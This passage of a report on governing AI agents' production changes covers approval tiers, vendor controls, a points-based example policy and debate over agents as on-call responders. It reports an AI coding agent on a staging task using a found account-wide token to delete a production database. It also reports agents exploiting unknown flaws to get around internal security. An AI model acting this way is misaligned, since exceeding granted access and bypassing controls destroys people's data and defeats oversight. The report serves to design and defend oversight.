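That is 20% of all cases, as the paper reports. But of the 50 cases sent to reviewers, 30, or 60%, would not need review, which could lead to approval fatigue.

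A language model, Gemma 4 31B, made only four errors on the same scenarios and also allowed nothing dangerous. Even with no wrong permissions among the 70 scenarios that called for review or denial, the true rate of wrong permissions could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. The two people agreed on all 150 scenarios, which suggests that they were fairly clear-cut.

### What AWS and GitHub offer

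Cloud suppliers already give customers advice and tools for controlling the changes agents make. In *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, AWS advises customers to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions proceed, medium-risk actions proceed with notice to staff, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS also advises customers to monitor the length of the approval queue.

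AWS's security guidance is stricter. It lets agents read without approval but requires one reviewer even for a low-risk change. Restarting a harmless test program therefore needs approval under this guidance but not under the other document.

According to the same security guidance, the final rating of an action's risk should come from fixed rules. A language model may advise, but if it reads the same text as the agent, an instruction planted by an attacker could mislead both. This is a good reason not to replace VeriWeave's rules with Gemma based on 150 scenarios.

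AWS also allows standing approvals, which let an agent repeat a routine operation after a person has approved it once. The approval should name a particular command or resource, such as restarting the checkout service, and a person should be able to withdraw it. Approving "all restarts" would remove human oversight from a whole class of actions.

AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sets separate tiers for changes to the agent itself. Small wording changes to the agent's instructions need only automated tests, whereas a new model or more autonomy needs approval from a technical lead and a business owner. The guidance also allows low-risk requests to be approved automatically if nobody responds in time. That would be a poor rule for production changes, because more of them would go through without review as reviewers got busier.

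GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes limits that its software enforces on agents working in code repositories. By default, a workflow (an automated series of tasks) may start one other workflow and assign work to one other agent. If each agent could start three more, the fifth generation would have 243 agents. The default of one prevents that growth, but a chain of single agents can still continue until another limit stops it. An agent's work times out after 20 minutes unless the operator changes the setting.

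GitHub imposes a five-second delay between workflow starts and a ten-second delay between agent assignments, and customers can't switch off either one. These delays spread out bursts but would still permit 720 starts or 360 assignments an hour. An operator can also cap each user at between one and ten runs in a window of up to three hours, but by default GitHub exempts people with write access, so the cap doesn't apply to many of the accounts most able to alter the code.

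The agents have read-only access. A separate step checks and carries out their changes, and the operator can require a person's approval for sensitive ones. Neither AWS nor GitHub publishes figures on how many incidents these controls have prevented.

*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), a review of agents used to build and release software, found that controls outside the agent again provided most of the safety, through pull requests, permissions and approval gates. The review distinguishes an agent's work within a release process, such as repairing a failed build, from authority over the process itself, such as the power to change its approval gates or rollback thresholds. No system it examined gave agents that authority without human approval.

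Barnes and colleagues reviewed a selection of examples and relied partly on suppliers' public documents, which show what a product permits but not which passwords a customer has left accessible to an agent. They also warn that small extensions of an agent's authority can accumulate until people no longer control releases.

### An example policy

The policy below combines these ideas for a small company with three agents. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would base them on its review capacity. Each change uses up points.

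| Type of change | Points | Most in 24 hours | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server that stores no data | 1 | 10 | The agent |
| Edit or upgrade one service within its reviewed range | 3 | 5 | The agent, with a progressive rollout |
| Alter a setting that several services share | 8 | 2 | One engineer |
| Delete data, or do anything else that a rollback can't undo | 2, plus 10 extra | 1 | Two engineers |

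1. All agents and scripts together may spend at most 30 points in any 24 hours. A change that doesn't fit waits.
2. Each approval covers one exact command, works once and expires after 30 minutes. Before a deletion in production, software also confirms that a recent backup exists somewhere the deletion can't reach.
3. If a change introduces something new under the novelty test, or the answer is "unknown", agents stop changing that service until people have reviewed it.
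4. All agents stop for a synchronisation checkpoint every Thursday at 10:00. They stop earlier if the next change would take the points spent since the last checkpoint above 100.
5. After two failed repairs of the same service within 24 hours, agents leave it alone and page an engineer.
6. During an outage or an attack, the engineer on call may open an emergency allowance of 10 points for named services, for one hour. Emergency changes don't wait for the ordinary total or the checkpoint, but they keep the progressive rollout and the rules on deletion. Their points count towards the next checkpoint, and a colleague reviews them the next working day.
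7. Agents hold no production passwords or access tokens. A gateway holds them, classifies each change by fixed rules and counts the points. Only people may edit the policy.

The shared total covers the gap left by separate budgets for each agent, and the limits for each type keep routine restarts from using it all up. Google's SRSly also combines several kinds of constraint, because each covers cases that the others miss.

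With the extra 10 points, a deletion uses as much of the allowance as 12 restarts. This keeps irreversible changes rare and leaves room for few other changes on the same day. The points alone wouldn't protect a database, because an unused allowance always has room for one deletion, so two people must also approve the deletion. A company with thousands of servers would have to base the points on the share of machines affected, or a routine update could take months.

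### Ten changes in one day

Suppose it is Monday, and the agents have made no changes for 24 hours and have used 70 points since Thursday's checkpoint. Both restarts in the table fail to fix the fault.

| Time | Request | Result | Ordinary points in past 24 hours | Points since checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Restart a web server | Goes ahead | 1 | 71 |
| 02:25 | Restart it again | Goes ahead | 2 | 72 |
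| 02:40 | Restart it a third time | Refused, and the gateway pages an engineer | 2 | 72 |
| 09:15 | Upgrade the search program within its range | Goes ahead | 5 | 75 |
| 10:00 | Install a caching program the company has never used | Waits for a novelty review | 5 | 75 |
| 11:00 | Lengthen a time limit that all services share | One engineer approves | 13 | 83 |
| 13:30 | Delete a retired product's database, which has a separate backup | Two engineers approve | 25 | 95 |
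| 15:00 | Alter a memory limit that all services share | Waits, because the total would reach 33 | 25 | 95 |
| 16:30 | Patch the login page, which attackers are targeting | Goes ahead on the emergency allowance | 25 | 98 |
| 17:10 | Upgrade the email program within its range | Waits for a checkpoint, because the count would reach 101 | 25 | 98 |

Six changes go ahead and four don't. The memory limit change has to wait, even if the agent that requested it has done nothing else all day, because the other agents have used the points. The points from Monday's early restarts and upgrade become available again by 09:15 on Tuesday. The memory limit change can then go ahead if the team has finished its checkpoint and an engineer approves.

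If the team holds the early checkpoint at 09:00 on Tuesday, the agents are idle for almost 16 hours except in emergencies, and someone would have to wake an engineer if another web server broke overnight. A warning at 80 points would have let the team hold the checkpoint on Monday afternoon.

Five of the ten requests also needed someone's attention during the day. These examples cover nearly every kind of request, whereas most on a normal day would be restarts and small upgrades. The team could run the policy in VeriWeave's second stage for a few weeks to see whether 30 and 100 are sensible numbers.

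### The PocketOS deletion

On 25 April 2026, Jeremy Crane, who runs the car-rental software company PocketOS, described how an AI agent had deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was working on a routine task in a staging environment.

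The agent later said it had decided on its own to fix a "credential mismatch", according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026). A language model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence of why it acted, but how the agent gained access is clearer. PocketOS kept its database with the cloud company Railway. In Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's API directly. The token worked for the whole account, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

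A single command deleted the volume, the virtual disk that held the database. The command required no confirmation, according to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, but Railway later recovered all the data.

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours but immediately erased those deleted through its API. A Railway employee explains the difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion on 13 April. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to API deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets Railway's account as accepting some of the blame. PocketOS was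 also partly responsible, because a token with that much power was on a developer's machine.

Under the example policy, the deletion would have used 12 points and stayed within both the shared total and the limit of one deletion a day. The rule on irreversible changes would still have held the command until two engineers approved it. Even if both had approved it without reading it, the backup check would have blocked it because the only recent backups were in the volume itself.

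An approver might still not have recognised the volume as production, because the command identified it only by a string of letters and numbers. He and Yu's contract would be more useful here if it included the volume's name and environment, the services that used it and the location of its backups.

The policy would have been useless because the agent could have used the account-wide token to call Railway directly, bypassing the gateway. The seventh rule forbids agents to hold such tokens, but it doesn't remove tokens already stored on a disk. The company would have to run its agents on machines without account-wide tokens and issue short-lived ones that work only in the environment each agent is assigned to. Podala Narasimha's ban on production deletions would fail in the same way, because it applies only inside Kubernetes and Railway's interface is outside it.

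Railway's new delay applies whichever token the agent finds, so it protects against this route better than anything in the company's own gateway. The deletion can still interrupt the service. The delay can also be too short for data that nobody uses every day. If an agent deletes an archive on Friday evening, staff can restore it only until Sunday evening, before most of them return to work.

### Agents as first responders

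The example policy woke an engineer at 02:40 after two failed restarts. In the post "On-Call is Now Theatre", Boris Tane argues that agents can already do most on-call engineering work and should respond to alarms first. According to Hochstein's account of the proposal, agents would investigate incidents, repair what they can and page a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. Tane doubts that most teams will do this. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded a company based on it.

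Many night alarms need only a familiar repair. If agents respond first, as Tane proposes, engineers can sleep more and be more useful when a repair is unfamiliar. But agents can't respond first if every production repair waits for approval, as it does in Podala Narasimha's tiers, so Tane's proposal requires standing permission for at least some repairs.

Hochstein replies with Ashby's law, a principle from control theory that a controller must itself be complex if it has to handle many different situations. An agent that can repair almost anything is therefore hard for people to predict, which matters little until the system reaches a state the agent can't handle. He cites the crash of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases in which complex automation behaved unexpectedly.

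Hochstein also cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around internal security. He thinks that more capable models will be harder to predict. The incidents show that agents can choose methods people didn't expect, but not how often an agent on call would do so.

Tane and Hochstein disagree most about what an agent does when it meets a problem it can't solve. Tane expects it to page someone, while Hochstein fears it will first try repairs that make the problem worse. Testing whether a change is new doesn't settle this, because an agent may respond to a new fault with a familiar restart.

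A circuit breaker helps because it brings in a person after two failed repairs, even if the agent doesn't recognise that the problem is new. However, two repairs can do serious damage, and a repair that hides the fault for a few hours may not count as a failure.

Suppose agents handle 95 of every 100 incidents correctly, page someone promptly for four, and make one worse before anyone arrives. If each successful repair saves an engineer half an hour, the agents save about 48 hours of work. That outweighs the harm if the bad incident takes an extra afternoon to fix, but not if it destroys the company's data. Neither Tane nor Hochstein gives real rates. A team could estimate them by recreating old incidents in a test copy of its system, including some that its written procedures don't cover, and counting how often the agent calls for help before it does harm.

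The right choice may also differ by type of action. A team could let agents respond first with restarts, which use one point each in the example policy, but still require two people for a deletion in the middle of the night.
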